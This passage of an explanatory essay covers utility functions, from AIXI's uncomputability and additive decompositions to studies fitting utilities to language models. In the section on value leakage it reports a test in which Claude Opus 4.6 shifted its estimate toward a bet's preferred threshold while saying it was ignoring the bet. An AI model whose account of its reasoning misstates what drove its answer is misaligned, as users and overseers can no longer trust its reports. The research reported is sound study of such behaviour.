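This argument applies only when histories can be arbitrarily long. If an agent runs for a fixed number of steps and its utility function always halts, we can evaluate every history, although there can be more than a trillion of them after only 20 steps. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proving what a particular program rewards, but it does give designers a reason to write utility functions in a restricted form that is easy to check.

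### When no program can find the best action

Unrestricted programs also cause trouble when an agent's beliefs include them, as AIXI's do. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* explains that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probabilities, so AIXI has to include some hypotheses that eventually stop making predictions.

Even with bounded rewards, which avoid the undefined expected utilities in de Blanc's theorem, no program can compute AIXI's choices. Leike and Hutter prove this by supposing that a program does compute them and then designing an environment to contradict that assumption. The environment runs the program to predict AIXI's next action and gives a reward of 0 as long as AIXI takes the predicted action. Once AIXI does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on.

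This environment is a program, so AIXI gives it some weight $w$ above 0. As AIXI follows its policy and keeps receiving 0, the reward it expects from continuing eventually falls below $w$. But this environment would have given the same rewards so far, so its weight is still at least $w$. In this environment, departing from the policy would earn the maximum reward from then on, so departing is worth at least $w$ in expectation. AIXI should therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was optimal.

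A program can still approximate some uncomputable functions. A function is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer so that it approaches the true value, although we may never know how close it is. Leike and Hutter think any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless for guiding practical research. AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not limit computable. One obstacle is that a program may never be able to establish that two actions are exactly equally good. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any policy whose value is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best.

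Leike and Hutter also change the definition of value to count every reward the agent receives. For endless lives, the original definition counts only the rewards in futures where the environment never ends. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the second action has the higher value. With the new definition, they prove that some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit computable. However, finding such a policy can still be as hard as solving the halting problem, depending on the programming language used to define AIXI's prior.

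The uncomputability comes from AIXI's beliefs, not from a large utility function, since AIXI only adds up its rewards. If AIXI knew which environment it was in, and that environment never stopped producing observations, a program could compute a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends AIXI to any continuous utility function on histories, including histories that end. We then have to decide whether a hypothesis that stops making predictions means that the agent dies, or only that the hypothesis doesn't specify the rest of the future.

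The interpretation can change what the agent should do. In an example from the paper, an agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that amount, but rewards at step $t$ count for only $2^{-t}$ of their face value. Whenever the agent chooses 2, there is a probability of one half that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Always choosing 1 is worth

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1.$$

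If the agent dies when the predictions stop, always choosing 2 is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac23,$$

so it is better to choose 1. If the future is merely unknown, the paper considers a pessimistic rule that assumes the worst possible continuation. No reward is below 1, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every remaining step. This adds another 2/3, and always choosing 2 is now worth 4/3, which is better than the safe policy.

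The pessimistic rule has a computational advantage. If a program can calculate ever better lower bounds for the utility function, a program can also do the same for the value of the best policy. This can fail when the end of the predictions means death and some rewards are negative. The advantage also doesn't directly improve on the limit-computable approximation to AIXI, and ignorance of the future isn't in itself a reason to assume the worst.

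### Splitting a utility function into parts

Anna's 60 years of questions allowed for the possibility that every combination of features matters in its own way. Suppose instead that each feature has a weight, and the utility of a flat is the sum of the weights of the features it has:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the flat has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Twenty weights replace the table. At 10 questions each, Anna would finish in under four hours. We could also see at a glance whether the function ever penalizes a balcony.

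Weights can represent Anna's preferences only if they satisfy additive independence, which means that she is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each feature is as likely in one as in the other. Suppose one coin toss gives her a flat with either both a balcony and a garden or neither, and a second gives her a flat with either only a balcony or only a garden. Each feature has a probability of one half in both tosses, so additive independence requires her to be indifferent. But if she mainly wants somewhere to sit outside, she will prefer the second toss, which guarantees it. Weights cannot express this preference, or a wish for two things that are useful only together, such as a parking space and a car charger. Alice's task for Bob, to press different buttons in two rooms, failed for the same reason.

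Generalized additive independence is a weaker condition that allows some features to interact. We put the features into groups, which may overlap, and add up a separate function for each group:

$$U(x) = \sum_g f_g(x_g),$$

where $x_g$ lists the features in group $g$. Anna now has to be indifferent only between lotteries that agree on the probability of every combination within each group. Suppose the features form a chain in which each one interacts only with its neighbours. The groups are then the 19 adjacent pairs. Each pair has four combinations, so the functions take 19 × 4 = 76 numbers. (Some of these are redundant. One weight for each feature and one for each adjacent pair would be enough, or 39 in all.)

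| Form | Numbers for 20 features | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,048,576 | Preferences about anything other than the 20 features |
| Chain of adjacent pairs | 76 | Interactions between features that are not neighbours, or among three or more at once |
| Weights | 20 | Any interaction between features |

Structure also makes it easier to find the best combination. Suppose Anna is having a house built and can include any features she likes. With weights, she includes every feature whose weight is positive. With a chain, she can work along it one feature at a time. For each possible choice about feature 2, she finds the better choice about feature 1 and records the total. For each choice about feature 3, she uses those records to find the better choice about feature 2, and so on. In symbols, starting from $V_1 = 0$,

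$$V_{i+1}(x_{i+1}) = \max_{x_i}\,\bigl[V_i(x_i) + f_i(x_i, x_{i+1})\bigr].$$

She calculates four sums for each of the 19 pairs, 76 in all, instead of comparing a million houses. This is a form of dynamic programming, the technique that makes Markov rewards practical.

Splitting a life into steps saves even more. If the world can be in any of 100 states at each of 10 steps, there are $100^{10}$ possible histories. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, if the utility of a history is a discounted sum of values for its states, we need to store only 100 values and the discount factor. Engineers usually also simplify the robot's beliefs by assuming that the next state depends only on the present one. Even then, exact calculation is usually too slow, and many programs look only a few steps ahead. An agent that always sees the whole state can plan in polynomial time, but Leike and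 Hutter note that planning is undecidable in general when the agent sees only part of the state.

A utility function can have a short program even when it can't be split into a sum over smaller groups of features. For example, one line of code can test whether a flat has at least one of the 20 features, but the result depends on an interaction among all 20, so writing it as a sum over groups requires the full table.

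### Making many choices at once

Camara asks which utility functions an agent with limited time can maximize when it makes many choices at once. A shopper, for example, may face hundreds of products. Each choice offers a few lotteries, and she picks one from each independently of her other picks. With $n$ choices between two lotteries each, there are $2n$ lotteries but $2^n$ possible combinations.

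Camara calls an agent rational if it maximizes the expected value of some continuous utility function of the outcome. He calls its choices tractable if a program can produce them in polynomial time. This standard is generous, since it allows a running time proportional to the hundredth power of the length of the menu. It applies to the agent's choices across all menus, because a program could store the right answer for any one menu.

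Suppose that the choices are also symmetric, as when an investor cares how much income she gets but not which asset it comes from. Camara proves that, if P ≠ NP, the utility function of a rational and tractable agent must then be a sum of separate functions:

$$u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \cdots + u_n(x_n).$$

Such an agent can make each choice as if the others did not exist, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. An investor who cares only about her total income must be risk neutral, meaning she is indifferent between £50 for certain and a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing.

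In the proof, Camara shows that anyone who could quickly maximize a different symmetric utility function could also solve problems like the one with the switches. For example, someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils has utility 1 if she gets any fruit and 0 if she gets none. The problem to be solved is a list of conditions that each mention two switches. For each switch, she chooses between an "on" lottery and an "off" lottery. A single spin of a wheel with one equal sector for each condition settles all the lotteries. The "on" lottery pays a piece of fruit if the wheel stops at a condition that turning the switch on would meet, and the "off" lottery does the same for turning it off.

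She gets some fruit exactly when her settings meet the condition at which the wheel stops. For example, suppose the conditions are "1 on or 2 on", "1 off or 2 on" and "1 on or 2 off". Turning both switches on meets all three, so she is sure to get fruit. Turning on only switch 1 meets two, so her expected utility is 2/3. In general, her expected utility is the fraction of conditions her settings meet. To maximize it, she has to find the settings that meet the most conditions, and no fast method can always do this unless P = NP. Without chance, her problem would be easy, because any piece of fruit would do.

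If the choices are not symmetric, the agent can handle some interactions between them. In one of Camara's examples, someone decides where to live and what to buy. How much she wants petrol or snow boots depends on the city, but once the city is fixed, she can consider each product separately. She can work out what she would buy in each city and then choose the city. Her utility function is a sum over groups, like the one for Anna's chain, except that every group contains the city.

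Camara measures interaction with a graph that has a dot for each choice and a line between any two choices that interact. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest set of fully connected dots we can produce by deleting dots and merging connected ones. This number is 2 for a chain of any length, and $n$ if all $n$ choices interact with each other. Camara proves that for a rational and tractable agent, it can grow no faster than the logarithm of $n$. The proof assumes a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, roughly that 3-SAT takes exponential time even with some helpful information prepared in advance for each problem size.

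Camara also states a converse, that a polynomial-time agent can maximize any utility function that meets this condition. The agent goes through the choices one by one, as Anna did, and remembers the best plan for each combination of the later choices that matter. He calls this dynamic choice bracketing.

Camara's condition looks necessary for tractable choice, but not sufficient. Suppose the choices form a square grid and each interacts only with its neighbours. The grid's Hadwiger number is at most 4, because we can draw the grid without any lines crossing. But on a 100 by 100 grid, an agent that works through the rows has to remember a plan for each of the $2^{100}$ possible settings of the latest row. In general, finding the best combination on a grid is as hard as 3-SAT, and suitable lotteries can turn any such problem into a menu.

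### Doing better by departing from expected utility

An agent that cannot maximize what it cares about has to settle for something else. Suppose Clara wants to maximize the expected square root of her total income. She makes 100 choices, each between two lotteries, and one spin of a wheel with 102 equal sectors decides all the lotteries. In each choice, one lottery pays £1 if the wheel stops at a sector reserved for that choice, and the other pays £1 if it stops at sector 101 or 102.

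If she considers each choice separately, she takes the lottery on the last two sectors every time, because it is twice as likely to pay. She then has a 2/102 chance of £100, and the expected square root is 2/102 × 10 = 0.20. If she takes the reserved sector every time, she has a 100/102 chance of £1, for an expected square root of 0.98. With 10,000 choices and 10,002 sectors, considering each choice separately gives her only about 2 per cent of the best possible result. (An additive utility function that disliked money would choose the reserved sectors, but on other menus it would turn down free money.)

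Camara proves a general version of this, assuming a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. For many aims, including Clara's, no rational and tractable agent can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result as the number of choices grows.

Clara can do much better with a "greedy" rule. She takes the choices in order and makes each one as if all the later ones will pay nothing. For her first choice, she takes the lottery on the last two sectors, because a 2/102 chance of £1 is better than a 1/102 chance. For her second choice, taking those sectors again would add only

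$$\tfrac{2}{102}\,(\sqrt2 - 1) \approx \tfrac{0.83}{102},$$

while the reserved sector adds 1/102. So she takes the reserved sector, and she does the same for all the remaining choices. Her expected square root is 101/102, which is the best possible on this menu. Camara proves that the greedy rule always achieves at least half of the best possible result if the aim is quick to calculate, never falls as the amounts increase, and has diminishing returns.

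The greedy rule violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because its choices across all menus do not maximize the expected value of any continuous utility function of income. Camara concludes that an agent with limited time may be better off, by its own standards, making choices that an observer would call irrational.

This is consistent with the claim that every computable agent maximizes expected utility, which covers Clara because the greedy rule is a program. Camara's utility functions depend only on the outcome, and an agent has to use the same one for every menu. The wrapper's utility function can also depend on the menu, as it did for the agent with three offers, so it can reward Clara for following the greedy rule. But the wrapper doesn't show that the greedy rule is better than considering each choice separately, because we could build an equally good wrapper around either.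 We need Clara's original aim to compare them, even though she can't always maximize it.

In *Tractable Choice*, Camara answers the objection that people are not Turing machines. His theorems assume only that people can't quickly solve problems that computer scientists consider fundamentally hard. If someone could maximize a utility function that the theorems rule out, we could solve those problems by offering her suitable menus, which would be a remarkable discovery.

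Others object to judging a method by its worst case. Suppose a method finds the best option within a minute on 99 per cent of menus but takes a year on the rest. An agent could give up after a minute and choose something worse. Camara accepts that this may be reasonable, but points out that the agent is not rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. This defends the theorems well, but it also limits what they imply for an observer. A utility function with many interactions might correctly predict this agent's choices on 99 per cent of menus, although no agent could maximize it on every menu in the time available.

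*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 68 to 78 per cent of its experimental subjects as narrow bracketers, and only 6 to 13 per cent as considering their choices together. This fits Camara's theorem, although people might bracket narrowly for reasons other than saving computation.

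## When no short utility function fits: people and language models

Narrow bracketing is only one of the ways people depart from the short utility functions economists write for them. Sotala thought such departures were a reason to be very careful about applying utility functions to people at all. He didn't object to using them to design an AI, since we want an AI to be predictable and have stable preferences, but people are not very predictable or stable. He quoted the philosopher Tim van Gelder's complaint that utility theory doesn't explain where utilities come from, why they change, or why people dither before they choose.

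### Making up one's mind

As an alternative, Sotala described decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. The theory adds a process of deliberation to expected utility. In Sotala's example, option A gains 200 if one event happens and loses 200 if another does. Option B loses 500 in the first case and gains 500 in the second. If the first event has a probability of 0.6, A has an expected utility of 40 and B has −100, so a maximizer always chooses A.

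In decision field theory, a person's attention wanders between the two events. When she thinks about the first, A looks better by 700, and when she thinks about the second, B looks better by 700. She keeps a running total and chooses as soon as one option is far enough ahead. In a simple version, 60 per cent of her thoughts are about the first event and she stops when one option is $k$ thoughts ahead. She then chooses A with probability

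$$\frac{1}{1 + (2/3)^k}.$$

She chooses A 60 per cent of the time if she acts on her first thought, 77 per cent if she waits for a lead of $k = 3$ thoughts, and 98 per cent if $k = 10$. Habit can give one option a head start. If B starts one thought ahead and she stops at a lead of two, she chooses B 58 per cent of the time, although A is better. If she waits for a lead of ten, she chooses A 97 per cent of the time.

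The payoffs of 200 and 500 are still utilities. But the theory also has a threshold and a starting point, so it can predict how long she will take and explain why she falls back on habit when she is in a hurry. Sotala had come across the theory only two days earlier and didn't vouch for it. He said it keeps the payoffs fixed over time, which he thought was wrong for people. He also accepted that one could treat all these additions as a side effect of limited computing power, but he doubted this was the most useful way to think about people today.

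One commenter defended short utility functions by pointing to microeconomics, which assumes that people have a simple utility function and are reasonably good at maximizing it. With that assumption, it predicts quite well that people buy less of something when its price rises. Sotala agreed that this can be a useful simplification and said he should have mentioned it in the post.

Tyler answered with the wrapper, the conversion that a critic compared to a new file format. Sotala asked for a case where it would help. Tyler pointed to comparisons between people and machines, and said he had found it enlightening to think of himself as a utility maximizer. Sotala said he had learned more about his own goals from writing that would be pointless to translate into utilities.

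Suppose we built a wrapper around decision field theory and recorded the person's wandering thoughts as part of the history. The wrapper's utility function would give 1 to whichever option her thoughts led her to and 0 to the other. The payoffs of 200 and 500, which we would want to compare with a machine's utilities, would be hidden inside the copied program.

### Crystal spheres and tolerances

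Another objection on LessWrong was that describing a person's utility function takes more bits than describing their interests and tolerances. The commenter compared utility functions to the nested crystal spheres that ancient astronomers used to explain the movements of the planets. Astronomers could match the observations better by adding more spheres, but Newton's laws make the same predictions with a much shorter description.

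If any utility function is allowed, the difference can't be large, because we can build the description of interests and tolerances into the utility function. The objection is stronger against utility functions that depend only on outcomes. Suppose Ben turns the heating on when his room falls below 18 degrees and leaves it on until the room reaches 22. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room is warming up or cooling down. If Ben doesn't mind using the switch, no utility function that depends only on temperature makes this behavior his only best option.

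We can fix the utility function by adding a penalty for getting up to touch the switch. Ben then has a reason to wait until the room is uncomfortable and to heat it well past the point where he got up. But to work out when he will get up, we also need a planner and a model of how fast the room warms and cools. The two tolerances, 18 and 22, describe his behaviour in far fewer bits.

The two descriptions predict different behaviour if someone gives Ben a remote control. If he was avoiding the effort of getting up, he should now keep the room closer to his favourite temperature. If he was just following a habit, he will keep switching at 18 and 22. Giving him the remote control might therefore show which description is right, which counting bits doesn't do.

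### A utility function in the genome

One defender of the representation claim thought it quite likely that the human utility function is essentially coded in the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits, so the whole genome takes

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits},$$

or about 775 megabytes. That is about as much as the text of 1,500 novels. It is tiny compared with a brain, which has something like 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, a list of them would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times as much as the genome.

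The defender's opponent replied that DNA is a recipe, not a blueprint. To get a utility function out of it, we would have to simulate an embryo's growth and then the resulting brain. He asked why we shouldn't say instead that the laws of physics contain the human utility function, since they also lead to humans if applied for long enough. The defender thought the laws of physics were probably too short to contain it.

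Levin's measure would barely penalize such slow simulations, but their running time matters a lot to anyone using the function. The opponent imagined that comparing two possible worlds might take $10^{15}$ operations, or more than 11 days at a billion operations a second.

The genome also leaves out the culture that a child grows up in, and the opponent doubted that we would like the results of a human utility function without culture. The defender accepted that culture influences what people want, and said this was why he had written "essentially". But identical twins have nearly the same genome and can still want different things, so an adult's utility function must depend on more than the genome.

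The genome's size of 775 megabytes suggests that whatever people want from birth is much simpler than a full description of a brain. An adult's utility function could be larger than 775 megabytes, because a lifetime of experience could add to it, or smaller, because much of the genome has nothing to do with preferences.

### Is human value complex?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has long argued that human value is complex, meaning no short description captures what people care about. He also argues that it is fragile, because leaving out one part can ruin the rest. In one of his examples, a powerful AI with every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

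The genome estimate is compatible with this, because even a one-megabyte utility function would be far longer than "maximize happiness" and far too long for anyone to write down from introspection.

Grace has questioned what follows from the complexity of human values. Human faces are complex too, and a face without a nose would be badly wrong. Yet programs that have learned from photographs can produce faces that look normal, though nobody wrote down a list of what a face needs. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift in thinking about values. Researchers once worried that a robot told to make dinner would find the fridge empty and cook the family cat. Many became less worried after large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned a great deal of common sense about human norms from text.

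This is good evidence that a machine can learn a long utility function that nobody could write out, but weaker evidence that the machine will act on it. A program can predict what people want without those predictions having much influence on what it does.

### Thousands of gambles

Experiments on choices between gambles can test whether a longer utility function would fit people better. The usual alternative to expected utility is prospect theory, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a starting point, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and give small probabilities too much weight.

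In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that covered nearly 10,000 choices between pairs of gambles. They used neural networks to search for the best version of each theory of how people choose. For expected utility, the network could learn a utility function of almost any shape, but the rest of the calculation stayed the same. The learned function predicted people's choices better than the standard utility formulas did, but prospect theory predicted them better still when a network learned its functions too. The most accurate models let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble.

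A longer utility function of money therefore wasn't enough, because people's choices, like Maurice's, depended on things that such a function can't represent. Peterson and colleagues also found a fairly compact model that was almost as accurate as their most flexible network. It switches between two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities.

Drew Fudenberg and colleagues have proposed a measure of how much of the predictable part of behaviour a theory explains, which they call completeness:

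$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}.$$

Here $E$ is the average prediction error, first for a naive rule, then for the theory, then for the best possible prediction from the same information. If these errors are 100, 62 and 60, the theory is 95 per cent complete. Nearly all of its remaining error is noise that no theory could predict from the same information. Prospect theory scored about 95 per cent on data about how much money people would accept in place of simple gambles.

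A very flexible theory could score well on almost any data, so Fudenberg and other colleagues also measure restrictiveness. They invent data for imaginary people who obey only a few basic rules, such as preferring more money to less, and see how badly the theory fits that data. Prospect theory fit much of the invented data fairly well, which makes its 95 per cent less impressive. The wrapper would be 100 per cent complete and not restrictive at all.

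### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and put the outcomes in both orders.

They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which allows for inconsistent answers. Let $d$ be the difference between the averages of two outcomes $x$ and $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their variances. The predicted probability that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

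$$\Phi(d/s),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $z$. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 84 per cent.

This utility function is a table of 1,000 numbers, which is long compared with Anna's 20 weights but much shorter than a list of answers for all 124,750 pairs of outcomes. The table could also have failed to fit the answers. If a model answered by tossing coins, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a circle like Maurice's. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' answers more accurately than smaller models' answers.

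Mazeika and colleagues found other signs of utility maximization in the larger models. The utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes than in smaller models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

The most striking results concerned human lives. For lives saved in each country, a curve with just two numbers usually fitted the utilities well:

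$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where $N$ is the number of lives and $X$ is the country. By comparing these curves, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The logarithm makes such exchange rates very sensitive to $a$ and $b$. If two countries have the same $a$ and their values of $b$ differ by $\Delta$, the exchange rate is $e^{\Delta/a}$. With $a = 1$, a gap of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one. With $a = 0.1$, a gap of 0.23 is enough. So an extreme exchange rate can mean that a model strongly prefers one country, or that it has a slight preference and hardly reacts to the number of lives.

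### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked their questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same.

In all these checks, however, the models had to pick one of the two outcomes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o but changed the available answers. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, as before. On a five-point scale with a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison, for all 11 countries.

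Mazeika and colleagues had already noticed that when a model has no clear preference, it sometimes picks "A" whichever outcome comes first. They treated this as a way to express indifference and averaged it out. But averaging can't remove a slight preference for one country that appears only when the model isn't allowed to call a tie. The ranking describes GPT-4o's forced choices, but it doesn't show what the model would do when it can treat the countries equally.

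Other changes to a prompt also affect models' answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported that OpenAI's reasoning models give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated their study with several versions of each prompt. When the trolley problem was reworded to remove distracting features, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100 per cent of the time, as did the reasoning models.

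In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the most advanced models in the sample were the most sensitive to context, so this sensitivity may not fade as models improve. This may be because they infer what the user wants from the context and choose accordingly. If so, their measured preferences partly reflect their inferences about the user.

### Do the utilities matter elsewhere?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models. They used four kinds of outcome: political policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by country and by animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

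They then tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Other language models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome each writer had been offered.

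| Comparison | Share of wins for the first text |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did better work when the prompt asked for it and worse work for harmful causes, but their own utilities made no detectable difference to quality. A utility function that predicts 94 per cent of a model's choices between outcomes did not detectably help predict how well the model would write.

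In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found cases where preferences do carry over. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, and in separate conversations asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models picked the activities they liked more often. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

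In another of their tests, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total and mentions a bet that will send money to a good or a bad cause, depending on the estimate. In one run, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. The model started at 54 million and revised its estimate step by step down to 36 million, while stating that it was ignoring the bet.

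These results may be compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. Preferring good causes to bad ones is a general value, and harmful outcomes did affect the quality of the writing. A preference for saving people of one nationality over another may come mostly from forcing the model to choose. That would explain why it didn't affect an essay, but nobody has tested this explanation directly. Betley and colleagues don't claim that models pursue the same values in every situation.

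*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models showed more concern for others and for the environment when asked about their preferences than when playing strategic games. In the games, they favoured their own payoff more than the fitted preferences predicted. The paper improves its predictions by estimating preferences and decision errors together, much as decision field theory combines payoffs with a process of deliberation.

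### Three costs

The opposite approach is to start with a very short utility function and measure its errors. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for medical diagnosis. A language model read about a patient and could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability $p$ that the patient was ill.

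The utility function has only three numbers: the cost $c_{FP}$ of diagnosing a healthy patient as ill, the cost $c_{FN}$ of missing an illness, and the cost $c_D$ of deferring. The expected costs of the three options are

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad p\,c_{FN}, \qquad c_D.$$

If the penalties are 1, 4 and 0.3, for example, a maximizer diagnoses the illness when $p$ is above 0.7, rules it out when $p$ is below 0.075 and defers in between.

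Yamin and colleagues found the costs that best explained each model's decisions, and also asked the models what costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs led to the decision that the model actually made:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
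| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

Three fitted numbers explain most of the decisions, and explain them better than the models' own reports do. But in some of the medical settings the models almost always deferred, so the rule "always defer" would explain their decisions there about as well without using any probabilities. The middle column therefore probably makes the utility function look more informative than it is.

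The excellent results in the last column rely on different utilities. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less, as if deferring had a lower utility. The umbrella walker's forecast could change without changing how much she minded getting wet. For these models, information that should have affected only their beliefs also changed the utilities that best described them.

This makes some predictions inaccurate. Yamin and colleagues used the original costs to predict how much each model would improve when given the true probabilities, and the correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they used costs fitted to the new decisions, but this required seeing those decisions first. When they instead told the models which costs to use and assumed the models would adopt them exactly, their advance predictions had a correlation of 0.56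 with the actual improvements.

### How long should the function be?

When no short utility function fits perfectly, we can accept a long one, accept a short one that makes mistakes, or use another kind of model. One way to compare them is to count the bits needed to correct the mistakes. If a function is $|U|$ bits long and gets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $N$ two-way choices wrong, a complete record of the choices takes about

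$$|U| + N\,H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

Suppose a short function is right 80 per cent of the time, and one that is 10,000 bits longer is right 90 per cent of the time. Correcting their errors takes 0.72 bits per choice for the short function and 0.47 for the long one, so the longer function saves more bits than it adds only after about 40,000 choices. An online shop that records millions of purchases should use the longer function, but the short one is better for predicting a friend's next few purchases.

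The same sum works for models without a utility function, if we count the whole program each time, including any planner. Ben's two tolerances would do better than a utility function, at least while he doesn't have the remote control. For gambles, something like Peterson and colleagues' compact mixture would do better than a longer utility function of money, because the extra length doesn't remove the errors.

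But the formula only counts the kinds of choices we have already seen. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities would do very well on pairs of outcomes but not help at all with essays. So we also have to test a model on the kind of behaviour we want to predict. A long function has more numbers to adjust, so it can easily fit quirks of the original questions.

We may also want to help someone, not just predict what she does, and even a perfect predictor can leave open what she wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows. Someone looking for a flat for Anna would still do better with her 20 weights than with a full table that she would never finish filling in. If the weights miss that she wants a balcony or a garden but doesn't need both, she can say so when she sees the first list of flats.
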